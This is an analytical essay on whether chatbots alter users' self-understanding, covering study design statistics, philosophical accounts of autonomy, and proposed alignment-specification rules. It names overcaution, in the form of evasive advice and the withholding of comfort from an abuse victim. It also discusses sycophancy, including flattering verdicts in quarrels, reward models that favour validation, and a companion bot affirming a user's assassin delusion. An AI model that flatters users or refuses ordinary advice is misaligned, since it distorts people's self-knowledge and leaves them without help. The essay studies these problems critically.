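Researchers usually express an effect as a *standardised difference*, $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). Many of the effects on self-beliefs so far are around 0.2 or smaller. Studies commonly aim for 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

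$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or 393 people in each group. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 in each group.

Li and colleagues had 46 people in each group, which in a simple comparison is enough to detect a difference of about 0.58 (the square root of 15.7 ÷ 46). If the true difference were 0.2, a study of that size would detect it only about 16 per cent of the time. Any significant result would also exaggerate the difference, because it would have to reach about 0.41, twice the true value, to be significant.

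A study can need fewer participants if it also measures them beforehand. If first and second scores correlate at $r$, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by $1 - r^2$. With a correlation of 0.82, the required sample falls from 393 people to 129. This helps explain how Guan could detect such small differences with about 80 people per group. Guan did not use a power calculation to choose that number, but worked out afterwards what the study could have detected.

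The saving is smaller in long studies because scores taken months apart correlate less strongly. People also drop out, and if 30 per cent leave, researchers have to recruit 562 people per group to finish with 393. Showing that chatbots affect some people differently from others requires far more participants. To detect a difference of 0.2 between the effects on people with low and high self-esteem, a study would need about 1,570 people per group, half of them with low self-esteem.

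### Checking an automated reader of chat logs

Researchers who study real conversations use a model to classify messages, for example by marking those in which users criticise their own character. To check the classifier, people label a random sample of messages without seeing its labels. Researchers then calculate the classifier's *precision*, which is the share of marked messages that belong in the category, and its *recall*, which is the share of messages in the category that it marked.

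When few messages contain self-criticism, a classifier can label almost all messages correctly and still be wrong about most of those it marks as self-critical. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages contain self-criticism. The classifier marks 90 of them, but it also marks 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 messages. It has classified 98 per cent of all messages correctly, but only 90 of the 288 messages it marked contain self-criticism, a precision of 31 per cent. Counting the marked messages would make self-criticism appear nearly three times as common as it is.

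The human labels need checking too, because people can agree by luck. If two people each mark 10 per cent of messages at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of them, mostly by both leaving a message unmarked. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two people agreed on 91 per cent of messages, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5, or halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

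Moore and colleagues' raters confirmed 4 of the 13 matches for grand significance. With so few matches checked, the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 58 per cent.

Even a perfect classifier would measure what users wrote, not what they came to believe. Someone who types "I'm a terrible friend" may believe it, may want the chatbot to disagree, or may be joking. Someone whose self-view has changed may never mention it. Researchers could test how well users' writing reflects their beliefs by asking some users to rate themselves before and after their conversations, then checking whether the classifier's results predict how their ratings changed.

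### Behaviour and reports from friends

Ratings from people who know the user can provide a check that doesn't depend on the user's own standard. If Tom's wife rates his patience the same before and after his month with the chatbot, his lower self-rating probably doesn't reflect a change in how he treats her. She shouldn't know which chatbot he used or what the study is about. But other people can only report what they see, so their ratings can't show that a private belief stayed the same.

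Behaviour can also fail to reflect a change in self-view. A woman who feels more confident may still avoid asking for a raise because her company is cutting jobs. Researchers should therefore choose behaviour that is closely tied to the belief and easy to carry out. For self-efficacy, they could time how long people persist with a difficult puzzle. For guilt about a quarrel, they could ask both people a week later whether the participant had apologised.

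However, measuring people's moral self can affect how morally they then behave, as Jordan, Mullen and Leliveld note in *The intrapersonal level*. Piazza and Giner-Sorolla (2011), in *Self-report scale for differentiating state experiences of guilt and shame*, advise leaving out questions about urges, such as the urge to make amends, when the study is about what people do. Researchers can also randomly assign half of the participants to complete the behavioural task before the questionnaire.

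### A study that could show a lasting change

To show that AI caused a lasting change in self-concept, a study would have to combine most of these precautions. It could test whether people come to see themselves as more outgoing after using an outgoing chatbot, as follows:

1. Recruit 2,248 adults without selecting for low or high self-esteem, and randomly assign 562 to each of four groups. One group uses an outgoing chatbot, one uses a reserved chatbot, one keeps a diary and one does nothing.
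2. Have the first three groups spend 15 minutes on the same personal topics, three times a week for four weeks. Both chatbots are equally warm, and neither comments on the user's character. A validated classifier checks the transcripts for this.
3. Measure self-concept before the first session, after four weeks and again six months later. The main measure makes people choose between equally attractive descriptions, such as "I get conversations going" and "I think before I speak". Self-esteem, self-concept clarity and the Twenty Statements Test are secondary.
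4. Have a random fifth of each group skip the first questionnaire, and have everyone else rate a few invented people each time.
5. Ask a friend of each participant to rate them at the same three points, and count how many social invitations participants make and accept in a typical week.
6. Publish the analysis plan in advance, include everyone who was assigned to a group, and record how much people use other chatbots.

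The study would mainly test whether, after six months, people who had used the outgoing chatbot described themselves as more outgoing than people who had used the reserved one. A general lift in mood couldn't easily explain such a difference. Comparing both groups with the diary group would show which chatbot had changed how people described themselves. If participants' ratings of the invented people hadn't changed, a shift in their standard for what counts as outgoing would be an unlikely explanation.

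If both chatbot groups gained self-esteem compared with the diary group but described their personalities in the same way as each other, that would suggest that chatbots make people feel better about themselves without passing on their traits. If self-descriptions differed between the chatbot groups but friends' reports and social habits didn't, people would have changed how they see themselves without visibly changing how they live.

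A fifth group that texted with human partners would show whether AI influences people more than another person does. This group isn't needed to show that AI has an effect, and it would be expensive because the partners would have to chat for nearly 1,700 hours to hold 12 conversations with each of 562 people.

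## When influence on self-understanding threatens autonomy

Even a study that showed a lasting change in self-concept would not show whether the change wronged anyone. Friends, teachers and therapists regularly change how people see themselves, often without asking first. A teacher who tells a shy pupil that she writes well may change the course of her life, and few people would object. So what makes some influence of this kind wrong?

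Many philosophers would answer in terms of *personal autonomy*, or governing oneself. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) defines this as living by one's own reasons and motives, not ones that come from manipulation. People can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs his own life but can't stop smoking. Chatbots probably don't threaten most users' ability to run their lives, but they may threaten users' autonomy over a particular belief about themselves, such as whether they treated someone fairly.

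### Endorsing a belief on reflection

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote his remark that such an addict can call what moves him "a force other than his own". In Frankfurt's account, people have free will when they want to have the desires that move them.

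In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) describes how people notice what they feel, approve or disapprove of it, and may want to stay as they are or be different. People's beliefs about themselves matter to autonomy because this reflection starts from them. For example, a man who wrongly thinks he is even-tempered won't try to control his temper.

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) likewise holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them. He also requires procedural independence, meaning that nobody has interfered with their reflection in a way that makes its result alien to them. In *Personal Autonomy*, Vice (1999) argues that people can meet both conditions and still lack autonomy.

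These accounts deal mainly with desires, and beliefs raise an extra problem. Suppose Marcus mocks his sister's divorce at a family dinner. When he tells a chatbot about it, it replies that he was only lightening the mood. Marcus thinks this over and wholeheartedly agrees. Endorsing a desire may make it his own, but liking the belief that he did nothing wrong doesn't make it any truer. People also don't have to approve of what a self-belief describes for it to be their own. Daniel can fully accept that he lied about the rent without approving of the lie.

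Marcus's reflection may also be unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that manipulation can taint people's judgements about their desires as much as the desires themselves, so each judgement needs another to check it. This problem is hard to avoid when people judge beliefs about themselves. Marcus relies on his view of himself as fair-minded to decide whether the chatbot was right about him, and the chatbot has just strengthened that view.

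### Accepting how the belief came about

The philosopher John Christman judges autonomy by how a person's desires developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his view that people are autonomous about a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited their self-reflection and that they weren't deceiving themselves. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) examines his related idea of *non-alienation*, which is roughly that people should be able to learn how they acquired a trait without feeling that it isn't really theirs.

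Christman left open whether his account extends to beliefs, but it suggests testing a chatbot's influence by telling users how it worked and seeing whether they object. Suppose Marcus learns that the chatbot would have sided with his sister if she had asked first, as some models did in Klem and Peters' study. If he then stops trusting the verdict, he didn't hold it autonomously. The shy pupil, by contrast, would keep her belief if she learned that her teacher gives only sincere praise.

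The test has limits. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* considers the problem that reflective accounts seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Some people also don't object to influences that have harmed them. A woman whose family taught her that her opinions don't count may look back on her upbringing and see nothing wrong with it.

### Autonomy and other people

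Her case is central to *relational autonomy*, a family of views that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in a 2000 collection of feminist philosophy. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes two versions. On causal accounts, relationships help people develop and use their autonomy. On constitutive accounts, a person's social position is part of what autonomy is, so a woman under her husband's complete control may lack it even if she feels content.

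Critics reply that constitutive accounts can count people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist approves of. A nun may freely and rationally choose to obey her superiors. If a chatbot persuaded her that her vow was a symptom of oppression, a strict constitutive account might count this as a gain in autonomy. On Christman's account, whether she gained autonomy would depend on how she felt about the way she came to take her vow and the way the chatbot talked her out of it.

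There is less disagreement about self-trust. The philosopher Paul Benson has argued that to be autonomous, people need enough self-worth to trust their own ability to make decisions. Osler discusses *narrative gaslighting*, Regina Fabry's term for undermining someone's confidence that they can give a reliable account of their own life. This seems worse than leaving someone with a single false belief, because it weakens their ability to correct other false beliefs.

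### Descriptions that change the person

The philosopher Charles Taylor called human beings "self-interpreting animals" and argued that the way people interpret their feelings partly determines what those feelings are. For example, a woman might feel uneasy around a successful friend. If she decides this is envy, she may also feel ashamed. If a chatbot calls it ambition, she may feel energised instead. Taylor also thought these interpretations can be wrong. If she is spreading rumours about her friend, "ambition" leaves out something important.

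Descriptions can change whole groups of people too. *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay by the philosopher Ian Hacking in the London Review of Books, describes a *looping effect*, in which classifying people changes them, and those changes alter the classification. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. At first, patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added having many personalities to the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to draw out more of them. Hacking claims that by 1985 multiple personality had become a way to experience oneself or live among other people, which it had not been in 1955.

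A chatbot with a memory could produce a loop of this kind with one user. Suppose it tells a man that he is a "people-pleaser". He starts to notice favours he resents doing and mentions them in later chats, and the chatbot treats each one as further evidence. Soon even driving his mother to the doctor counts as people-pleasing. This loop could form in a few evenings, without the clinics, conferences and television talk shows that Hacking's loop needed. But it is a hypothetical extension of his idea, and the label may not spread beyond this one man.

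A new label can also do good. Hacking says biological explanations have a great moral benefit because they relieve people of responsibility. If a chemical imbalance causes overeating, overeating is no longer a moral defect. Similarly, a man who has long called himself lazy may blame himself less once a chatbot suggests he has ADHD. He could feel this relief even if the suggestion were wrong, so relief alone can't justify making it.

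### Chatbots as co-authors of a life story

Osler argues that people work out their life stories partly in conversation. A listener's questions draw attention to some events and away from others, and the listener's reactions affect how the speaker judges what they did. Software can do some of this without conversation. In one of her examples, a phone makes a video of family Christmas photos set to sentimental music, which suggests a loving family and leaves out the arguments nobody photographed. Someone who had left an abusive relationship might begin to doubt their memories after watching a similar video.

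A chatbot can go further, because it responds to the story as the user tells it. The first of Osler's three worries about this is bias. Chatbots learn from text full of stereotypes, so they may nudge people from marginalised groups toward stories that fit what the majority expects.

Osler also worries about *narrative deference*, philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term for when one person takes authority over the story of an experience that is central to someone else's life. Osler accepts that a chatbot can't supply memories the user has lost, but thinks users may defer to its interpretations. A clear interpretation is also tempting in itself, and she cites C. Thi Nguyen's argument that a sudden feeling of understanding encourages people to stop asking questions, whether or not they have understood anything.

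Her third worry is that users may have too much control. She describes Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a highly trained assassin, and his Replika companion, Sarai, assured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis.

A user can have too much control over a conversation with a chatbot and still defer to it too much. Marcus chooses what to tell the chatbot, so its reply largely repeats his own version of the dinner. He then trusts that version more because it seems to come from an impartial source.

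### Could machine feedback narrow the self?

In a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, the business researchers Selcen Ozturkcan, Inci Toral-Manson and colleagues argue that people who often deal with sociable machines may gradually reshape themselves into someone a machine can easily understand. They call this "robotoid humanness". Tangermann (2026), in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*, outlines the three stages they propose:

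1. The user enters an artificial social setting that invites real commitment.
2. The machine builds a distorted picture of the user from statistical patterns.
3. The user adapts to that picture.

The argument depends on a difference between human and machine feedback. People are unpredictable and disagree with each other, which gives everyone reasons to reconsider who they are. But "algorithmic feedback is engineered to converge", the researchers write, as quoted in Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026). They expect the narrowing to be worse when systems predict what people want from what they wanted before, when people let AI write their emails and dating profiles, and when affirmation on demand feels like a relationship. Toral-Manson told Nautilus that the type of use matters more than the amount. She expects little effect on someone who asks 20 questions a day about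 train times, but more on someone who talks to a chatbot every night about their day.

The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* overstates the research when it says the work "has found" that such machines can reshape or destabilise people's self-perception. The paper is entirely theoretical and involved no tests on people, as Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*.

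Toral-Manson sees early signs of the effect in people who write job applications for screening software and in writers who avoid certain words so that nobody mistakes them for a chatbot. But these people know what they are doing and why. An applicant can fill her CV with keywords without changing how she sees herself. Modern language models also handle rambling, misspelt messages well, so users have less need to simplify themselves than they did with older voice assistants.

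"Converge" could also mean either that feedback might make users more like each other or that it might make each user more like their own past self. Sycophancy suggests the second, since a model that agrees with everyone gives a stubborn user and a timid one different answers. The researchers propose measuring whether people express themselves more clearly, consistently and predictably over repeated conversations. Such a study could distinguish the two meanings by also checking whether users' self-descriptions become more alike. It would need to ask users directly what they believe about themselves.

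### Five criteria

No single account settles when influence is wrong, but together they suggest five things to check: whether users are aware of the influence, whether the resulting belief is accurate, whether they can contest it, what other perspectives they hear, and whose interests the influence serves.

A lack of *awareness* rarely makes an influence wrong by itself. People pick up their friends' jokes and opinions without noticing, and wouldn't mind if they found out. But users who haven't noticed an influence can't check it for other faults.

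*Accuracy* matters because endorsing a belief doesn't make it true. Taylor's argument is another reason to keep the standard loose, but Marcus's belief that he was being kind fails even a loose standard.

Users can reply to a chatbot whenever they like, but that doesn't guarantee they can *contest* its description of them. If Marcus's sister tells a chatbot "I don't think I was brave", it may agree at once, and she learns no more from that than from the original compliment. She can only really contest the description with someone who might hold their ground and give reasons. *Disputing Autonomy* makes the related criticism that Frankfurt's and Christman's approaches both struggle to explain how people claim, dispute and settle autonomy among themselves.

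A *range of other voices* gives people something to compare the chatbot's view with. In one of Hacking's examples, a doctor in Ontario responds to patients who announce they have multiple personality by asking for their health insurance card, and says that the person named on it is the only one he is treating. A patient he convinces will probably become a very different person than if a doctor who believed in the diagnosis had treated them. A chatbot can weaken other voices without silencing them. Interviewed in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), the sociologist Sherry Turkle says that people "start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". If so, they may come to see a friend's honest criticism as a fault in the friend.

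The last criterion is whose interests the influence serves. *Synthetic Sociality* (Dodik, 2026) describes a social reality that comes partly from privately owned models, over which the public has no democratic control. Osler retells a thought experiment by Robert Clowes about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who stores his favourite places in an app. After an update, the free version replaces them with tourist attractions, and Otto can't tell that these were never his favourites. Making money from influence isn't wrong in itself, since therapists charge fees too. It becomes a problem when the profit motive affects what people hear about themselves, as it would if a therapist praised clients to keep them coming back.

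### Three cases

The table applies these criteria to three kinds of influence.

| | Unnoticed shift in traits | Welcome but false acquittal | Deliberate rehearsal of an identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Usually none | Of the verdict, but not of the bias behind it | Full |
| Accuracy | Unknown | False | The user is trying to find out |
| Ability to contest | None until they notice | Available, but they have little wish to | High, since they can edit replies |
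| Other voices | Friends and family, as before | The other person's side is missing | Few at first, by choice |
| Interests served | Unclear | The user's comfort and perhaps the company's profits | Mainly the user's |

The unnoticed shift may be the least serious, although it looks worst when judged by users' awareness. In the GPT-4o experiment, people's self-ratings moved by a point or two, possibly because they were in a better mood. Researchers could apply Christman's test by showing participants their ratings from before and after the chat, explaining what may have caused the difference, and asking whether they mind. Most people probably wouldn't mind a two-point change caused by a better mood. They would have more reason to object to a large shift, or to a company that knew about one and didn't disclose it because it increased sales. A chatbot's default personality also reaches far more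 people than an influential friend does.

The false acquittal is the clearest wrong of the three, although Marcus is unlikely to complain about it. He endorses the verdict, so it passes a simple test of endorsement. But the verdict is inaccurate, and it probably also fails Christman's test if learning about the chatbot's bias would shake his trust. Marcus might answer that he only wanted comfort and doesn't care how he got it. That would weaken the complaint on his behalf, but his sister would still have one, because she is waiting for an apology that the chatbot's reply has made less likely. Accounts of autonomy focus on the person who holds the belief, so they leave out much of what is wrong here.

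The Character.AI user who tried out "he" and "him" keeps the most autonomy, because he chose and controlled the experiment. Practicing in private also let him find out how the words felt before he risked anyone's disapproval. Osler's worry about excessive control still applies, since Chail also had a companion that supported an identity he brought to it. But "I am a trained assassin" is a false factual claim, while trying out a pronoun doesn't commit the user to anything. Psychosis can also prevent people from weighing evidence about themselves, a capacity that most accounts of autonomy require. A chatbot's support for an identity can therefore be harmful even when the user chose that identity deliberately.

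### When the people nearby impose the self-image

Nobody starts with an undistorted view of themselves, though the criteria could suggest that users had one until a chatbot interfered. Cooley argued that people see themselves through how they imagine others judge them, and those others can be cruel or wrong. Osler notes that relatives may bring up someone's childhood mistakes until the person finds it hard to develop a more mature view of themselves, and that malicious partners may discourage any story in which the person is capable or independent. Taylor argued that people can suffer real harm when those around them reflect back a demeaning picture of them. On this view, keeping people away from outside influence would often leave them under a worse influence.

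A chatbot may be the first to offer someone a different view of themselves. Leila's partner has told her for years that their arguments are her fault. If a chatbot tells her that his taking her phone is a form of control, it changes what she believes about herself, perhaps before she has thought to question that belief. On a constitutive account of autonomy, she had little autonomy to lose, and the reply may help her gain some. The argument is stronger for lonely people. Osler draws on work that describes loneliness as partly a lack of recognition, which can weaken a person's sense of who they are, and she thinks a chatbot might provide some of that recognition.

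There are two reasons for caution. The first is Osler's point about bias, since a model that has absorbed a society's prejudices may repeat a demeaning image in a kinder tone. The second is that a chatbot user lacks the means of resistance that groups have had. Resistance is the last item on Hacking's list of the forces that make up kinds of people, and in it people try to take back control from the experts who classify them. In his most famous example, gay pride, gay people acted together in public and regained some control over the categories that psychiatry and the law had imposed on them. Someone who gets a better description from a chatbot at home does so alone, and doesn't control the description because a developer can change the model.

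Leila's partner could also claim that an AI has undermined her autonomy by turning her against him, and he may believe it. But the same criteria apply to his influence on her. He decides which friends she may see, punishes her for disagreeing, and benefits when she blames herself. If the chatbot encourages her to call a helpline or talk to a friend, she will hear from more people than he allows, including some who may disagree with the chatbot.

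## Should alignment specifications address users' identity?

Developers influence what a chatbot tells users before a conversation begins. Some publish an *alignment specification*, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. Both companies already have rules about honesty, flattery and dependence, and they could add one about what users come to believe about themselves.

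There is a fairly good case for a short rule about chatbots' judgments of users' conduct and character. The case for a rule to stop users from taking on a chatbot's personality is much weaker, because it isn't clear that this happens.

### What the rules cover now

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and to weigh users' "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. It says that people often see flattery as "corrosive", but that paternalism and moralising are disrespectful. It also tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives.

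Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, for example, but it's different if they have said they want to improve. This test works less well for beliefs about oneself. Marcus, who mocked his sister's divorce at dinner, would happily endorse both the chatbot's verdict that he was only lightening the mood and his reliance on the chatbot. Claude would have to catch the problem through its commitment to honesty instead.

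Askell and colleagues also want people to leave conversations "feeling better off", but falsely assuring users that they weren't at fault can have that effect. They clearly don't intend this, since they warn in the same passage against technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms their long-term ones. Still, how users feel afterwards is a poor guide to whether they understand themselves better. These passages address users' self-concept only by implication.

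OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The table is based on OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) and the updates listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

| Subject | What the model should do | Can users or developers override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Avoid it | Yes |
| Truthfulness and objectivity | Keep to them | Yes, but only with an explicit instruction |
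| Ties to other people | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant | No |
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Follow extra safeguards and encourage them to involve trusted adults | No |

OpenAI therefore protects users' relationships more firmly than it protects users from flattery. This makes some sense, because an adult may reasonably ask for a pep talk before an interview. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, the company wanted models to act like a "firm sounding board" for ideas instead of handing out praise. That guidance suits a request for feedback on a business plan better than a user's question about whether she is a good sister.

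In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also promised not to allow anyone to use its models for "undermining human autonomy". This promise seems aimed at deliberate misuse, but a model that flatters people by default could weaken their judgement without anyone using it for that purpose.

A few of OpenAI's rules do concern particular self-beliefs. In October 2025, the company added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania. The model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing their ungrounded beliefs, which would apply to someone who thinks he is a prophet. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) calls for extra care when discussing body image and disordered eating with teenagers. These rules deal with severe risks, while more ordinary self-beliefs, such as "I was right in that quarrel", fall under the general rules on honesty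 and sycophancy.

### Why training can miss self-understanding

Even a well-written rule may not hold if training rewards replies that break it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly at Google, argues that developers rely too heavily on whether people like a reply in the moment.

In a common method, people compare two replies and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict these choices. If a share $p$ of people prefer reply A to reply B, the scores should differ by

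$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer a reply telling Marcus that he was lightening the mood over one telling him that he hurt his sister. The flattering reply should then score about 1.39 higher (the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2), and training will push the chatbot toward replies like it. The difference would be the same whether Marcus came to understand himself better or worse, because people choose between the replies immediately, without hearing from his sister.

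Denton and colleagues expect training on human preferences to reward replies that leave users feeling confident, validated or empowered, but they ran no experiment. The evidence from Claude is mixed. Users tended to like conversations with potential for distortion, but the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested barely encouraged or discouraged such conversations. Developers can tell the people who compare replies to mark down flattery.

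Denton and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that sustained use can pull users' self-concepts toward a chatbot's personality. They cite the GPT-4o experiment, which involved only one short conversation.

Training models on written principles makes developers less dependent on users' approval. But Denton and colleagues point out that such training still mostly judges replies one at a time. A chatbot probably does no harm by telling a man once that he may be a people-pleaser. If it tells him this every week for a year, each reply could still look fine on its own.

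Measuring satisfaction over a longer period wouldn't necessarily help. The companies behind recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, first optimised for clicks and later for "long-term value". They mostly measured this by whether people kept coming back. By that standard, a chatbot would be doing well if Marcus returned every night to hear that he is a good brother.

### Are the existing rules enough?

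An honest chatbot that doesn't flatter will tell Marcus that he hurt his sister, so a separate rule about identity seems unnecessary. OpenAI's August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Leila's statement that "it was all my fault" could be such a premise.

But honesty gives a model less guidance when several descriptions are defensible. Suppose Marcus's sister asks a chatbot why she stayed until the end of the dinner. It could tell her that she was strong, that she wanted to keep the peace, or that she finds it hard to stand up to her brother. All three could be reasonable, but each would give her a different picture of herself. A rule against inventing facts doesn't help the model choose between them or require it to offer more than one.

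A rule against flattery also guards mainly against too much reassurance, not too little. Leila needs to hear that her partner's control over her isn't her fault. This is true, but a model that has learned to limit comforting replies may be less likely to say it.

A capable model might work all this out from general principles. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing narrow rules, which they worry can have side effects. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help when emotional subjects come up, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule against ever commenting on anyone's character could have the same effect.

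OpenAI gives several reasons for putting more guidance in writing. Intelligence alone doesn't settle questions of value, and people can debate a published rule more easily than a model's private judgement. Models also rarely know a user's full situation, which is the main difficulty when users describe quarrels or blame themselves. OpenAI also wants the Model Spec to be a complete list of the high-level policies that matter for evaluating its models. If a model's influence on users' beliefs about themselves is important enough to test, then by OpenAI's standard it belongs in the Model Spec.

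These positions are compatible, because a provision could explain the problem and leave the model to judge individual cases. This would address most of Anthropic's concern and still give the public something to criticise.

### Small effects on very many people

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that AI systems like its own interact with hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT users get the same default personality unless they change the settings, and OpenAI chooses that personality deliberately. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an OpenAI employee describes the aim as a personality that is warm and helpful but doesn't try to form emotional bonds.

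At this scale, even a small effect could matter. Suppose a chatbot permanently raised everyone's opinion of themselves by 0.1 standard deviations. If these opinions follow a bell curve, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 2.3 to 2.9 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the change in a friend, but among 100 million users, about 600,000 more people would have an extremely high opinion of themselves.

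Users might not notice the change in themselves either, in which case they wouldn't report it in the public feedback that OpenAI lists among its main reasons for updating the Model Spec. People soon complain when a model refuses harmless requests, but they may praise a model that makes them slightly too pleased with themselves.

However, no experiment has shown a permanent shift of this kind, and the default personality keeps changing. Between 22 January and 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced four changes to the tone or style of its Instant models. It made one model more conversational in January and more "measured and grounded" in February. If a chatbot's personality does affect users, some of the effects may cancel each other out.

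The evidence on verdicts is stronger, because experiments on quarrels showed that a chatbot's verdict affects how right people feel. Nobody knows how long this feeling lasts, but if someone decides not to apologize because of it, that may matter even if the feeling later fades.

A provision about what the model writes also doesn't have to wait for better evidence on lasting effects. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Model Spec no more than three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It could check well within that time whether its model tells each person in a quarrel that they're right, but not whether it had avoided changing users' self-concepts.

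### Advice that avoids the self is bad advice

If developers tried to prevent chatbots from having any influence on users' beliefs about themselves, models would have to refuse some requests for personal advice or give evasive replies like "only you can know that". A woman who asks how to apologise to her brother needs the chatbot to consider what she did to him, and a man who keeps losing jobs may need to hear that he interrupts people. Losing this kind of advice would most hurt people who have nobody else to ask.

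A vague instruction to be careful about identity would encourage models to avoid taking a position when users seem upset, which some already tend to do. This is probably the most serious practical risk of a provision on identity, but its supporters can reduce it by explicitly telling the model to answer.

Alignment specifications also have to avoid imposing one idea of a healthy self-image. Denton and colleagues note that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures. If a woman plans to give up her flat and move in with her elderly parents, one adviser may admire her loyalty while another may think she lacks self-respect. If a provision required models to promote independence, they might try to talk her out of something she values.

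But leaving such a provision out doesn't make a model neutral either. When Claude told users in family disputes that they owed their relatives nothing, it took a contestable view of family duty. A provision could instruct the model to find out what the woman thinks she owes her parents before judging her by someone else's standard.

### An illustrative provision

The following wording is only an illustration and doesn't come from any company's document:

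> People may remember what you tell them about themselves for a long time, and you usually know only their side. When someone asks what they are like or whether they are to blame, ask about anything that could change the answer, then answer as far as their account allows. Judge what they did separately from who they are. Don't make them think better or worse of themselves just to please them, keep them talking or seem tough. Offer labels such as "people-pleaser" as possibilities they can reject, and don't keep repeating those labels. Don't withhold comfort, or avoid naming threats, violence or control that someone describes, just because you have heard only one side.

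In OpenAI's system, this could be a default that adults can override with an explicit request, so a comedian could still ask for a merciless description of himself. It resembles Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, which recommends that a model state its disagreement, give a reason, move on and leave the decision to the user. Leaving the decision to Marcus works for whether he apologises, but what he did to his sister isn't his alone to decide.

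Marcus wants absolution and writes to a chatbot, "Please tell me I did nothing wrong." Under the provision, the chatbot might ask what he said and how his sister reacted. It can't forgive him on her behalf, but it would then tell him that mocking her divorce in front of the family was hurtful, that one remark doesn't make him a cruel brother, and that he could apologise.

The existing rules on honesty and sycophancy should already produce most of this reply. The provision mainly adds the distinction between the remark and Marcus's character, which could make the criticism easier to accept. But if he asks the same question every night, another careful verdict may do him little good, and the provision doesn't specify when the model should stop giving verdicts. Developers could add an instruction for the model to point out the repetition and ask what he hopes another answer will change.

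Leila, whose partner is abusive, tells a chatbot that she screamed at him and that it was all her fault. Her message doesn't mention that he had taken her phone, so the chatbot needs to ask what happened before it reassures her or agrees. Once she explains, it can tell her that his behaviour is controlling and that she isn't to blame for it.

The provision helps more in Leila's case than in Marcus's, because it warns against making people think worse of themselves as well as better. Without its last sentence, a cautious model might tell Leila that it has heard only one side, which could lead her to blame herself again.

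A controlling partner could still describe himself as the victim and show Leila the chatbot's reply as proof. The model can limit this by judging the acts he describes instead of declaring one person good and the other abusive, but it can't tell whether he is lying. Leila's partner reads her messages, so the chatbot also urgently needs to warn her that he might see this conversation. The provision omits this warning, so safety rules would have to cover it.

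**A teenager asking about a diagnosis.** A 15-year-old writes, "I lose everything and I can't sit through a lesson. Do I have ADHD?" A clinician can answer this question through an established assessment, unlike the question of whether Marcus is a good brother. The chatbot shouldn't tell the teenager whether they have ADHD.

Besides suggesting a doctor, the model could explain what an assessment involves and help the teenager write down when the problems happen, including occasions when they concentrate well. It could add that bad sleep or worry can also make concentrating hard. The instruction about labels matters here because a premature diagnosis could start a loop like the people-pleaser's. But a label can also bring relief, so the model shouldn't treat the question as a mistake.

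OpenAI's principles for under-18s already tell the model to encourage teenagers to involve trusted adults when there are credible risks, but applying them depends on identifying who is a teenager. OpenAI places people in ChatGPT for Teens if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give their age as 13 to 17, and those estimates will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults, but tells Claude that it may still meet minors and shouldn't guess users' ages from weak evidence. The provision applies at every age, so a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would still benefit from it.

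### Testing, choice and disclosure

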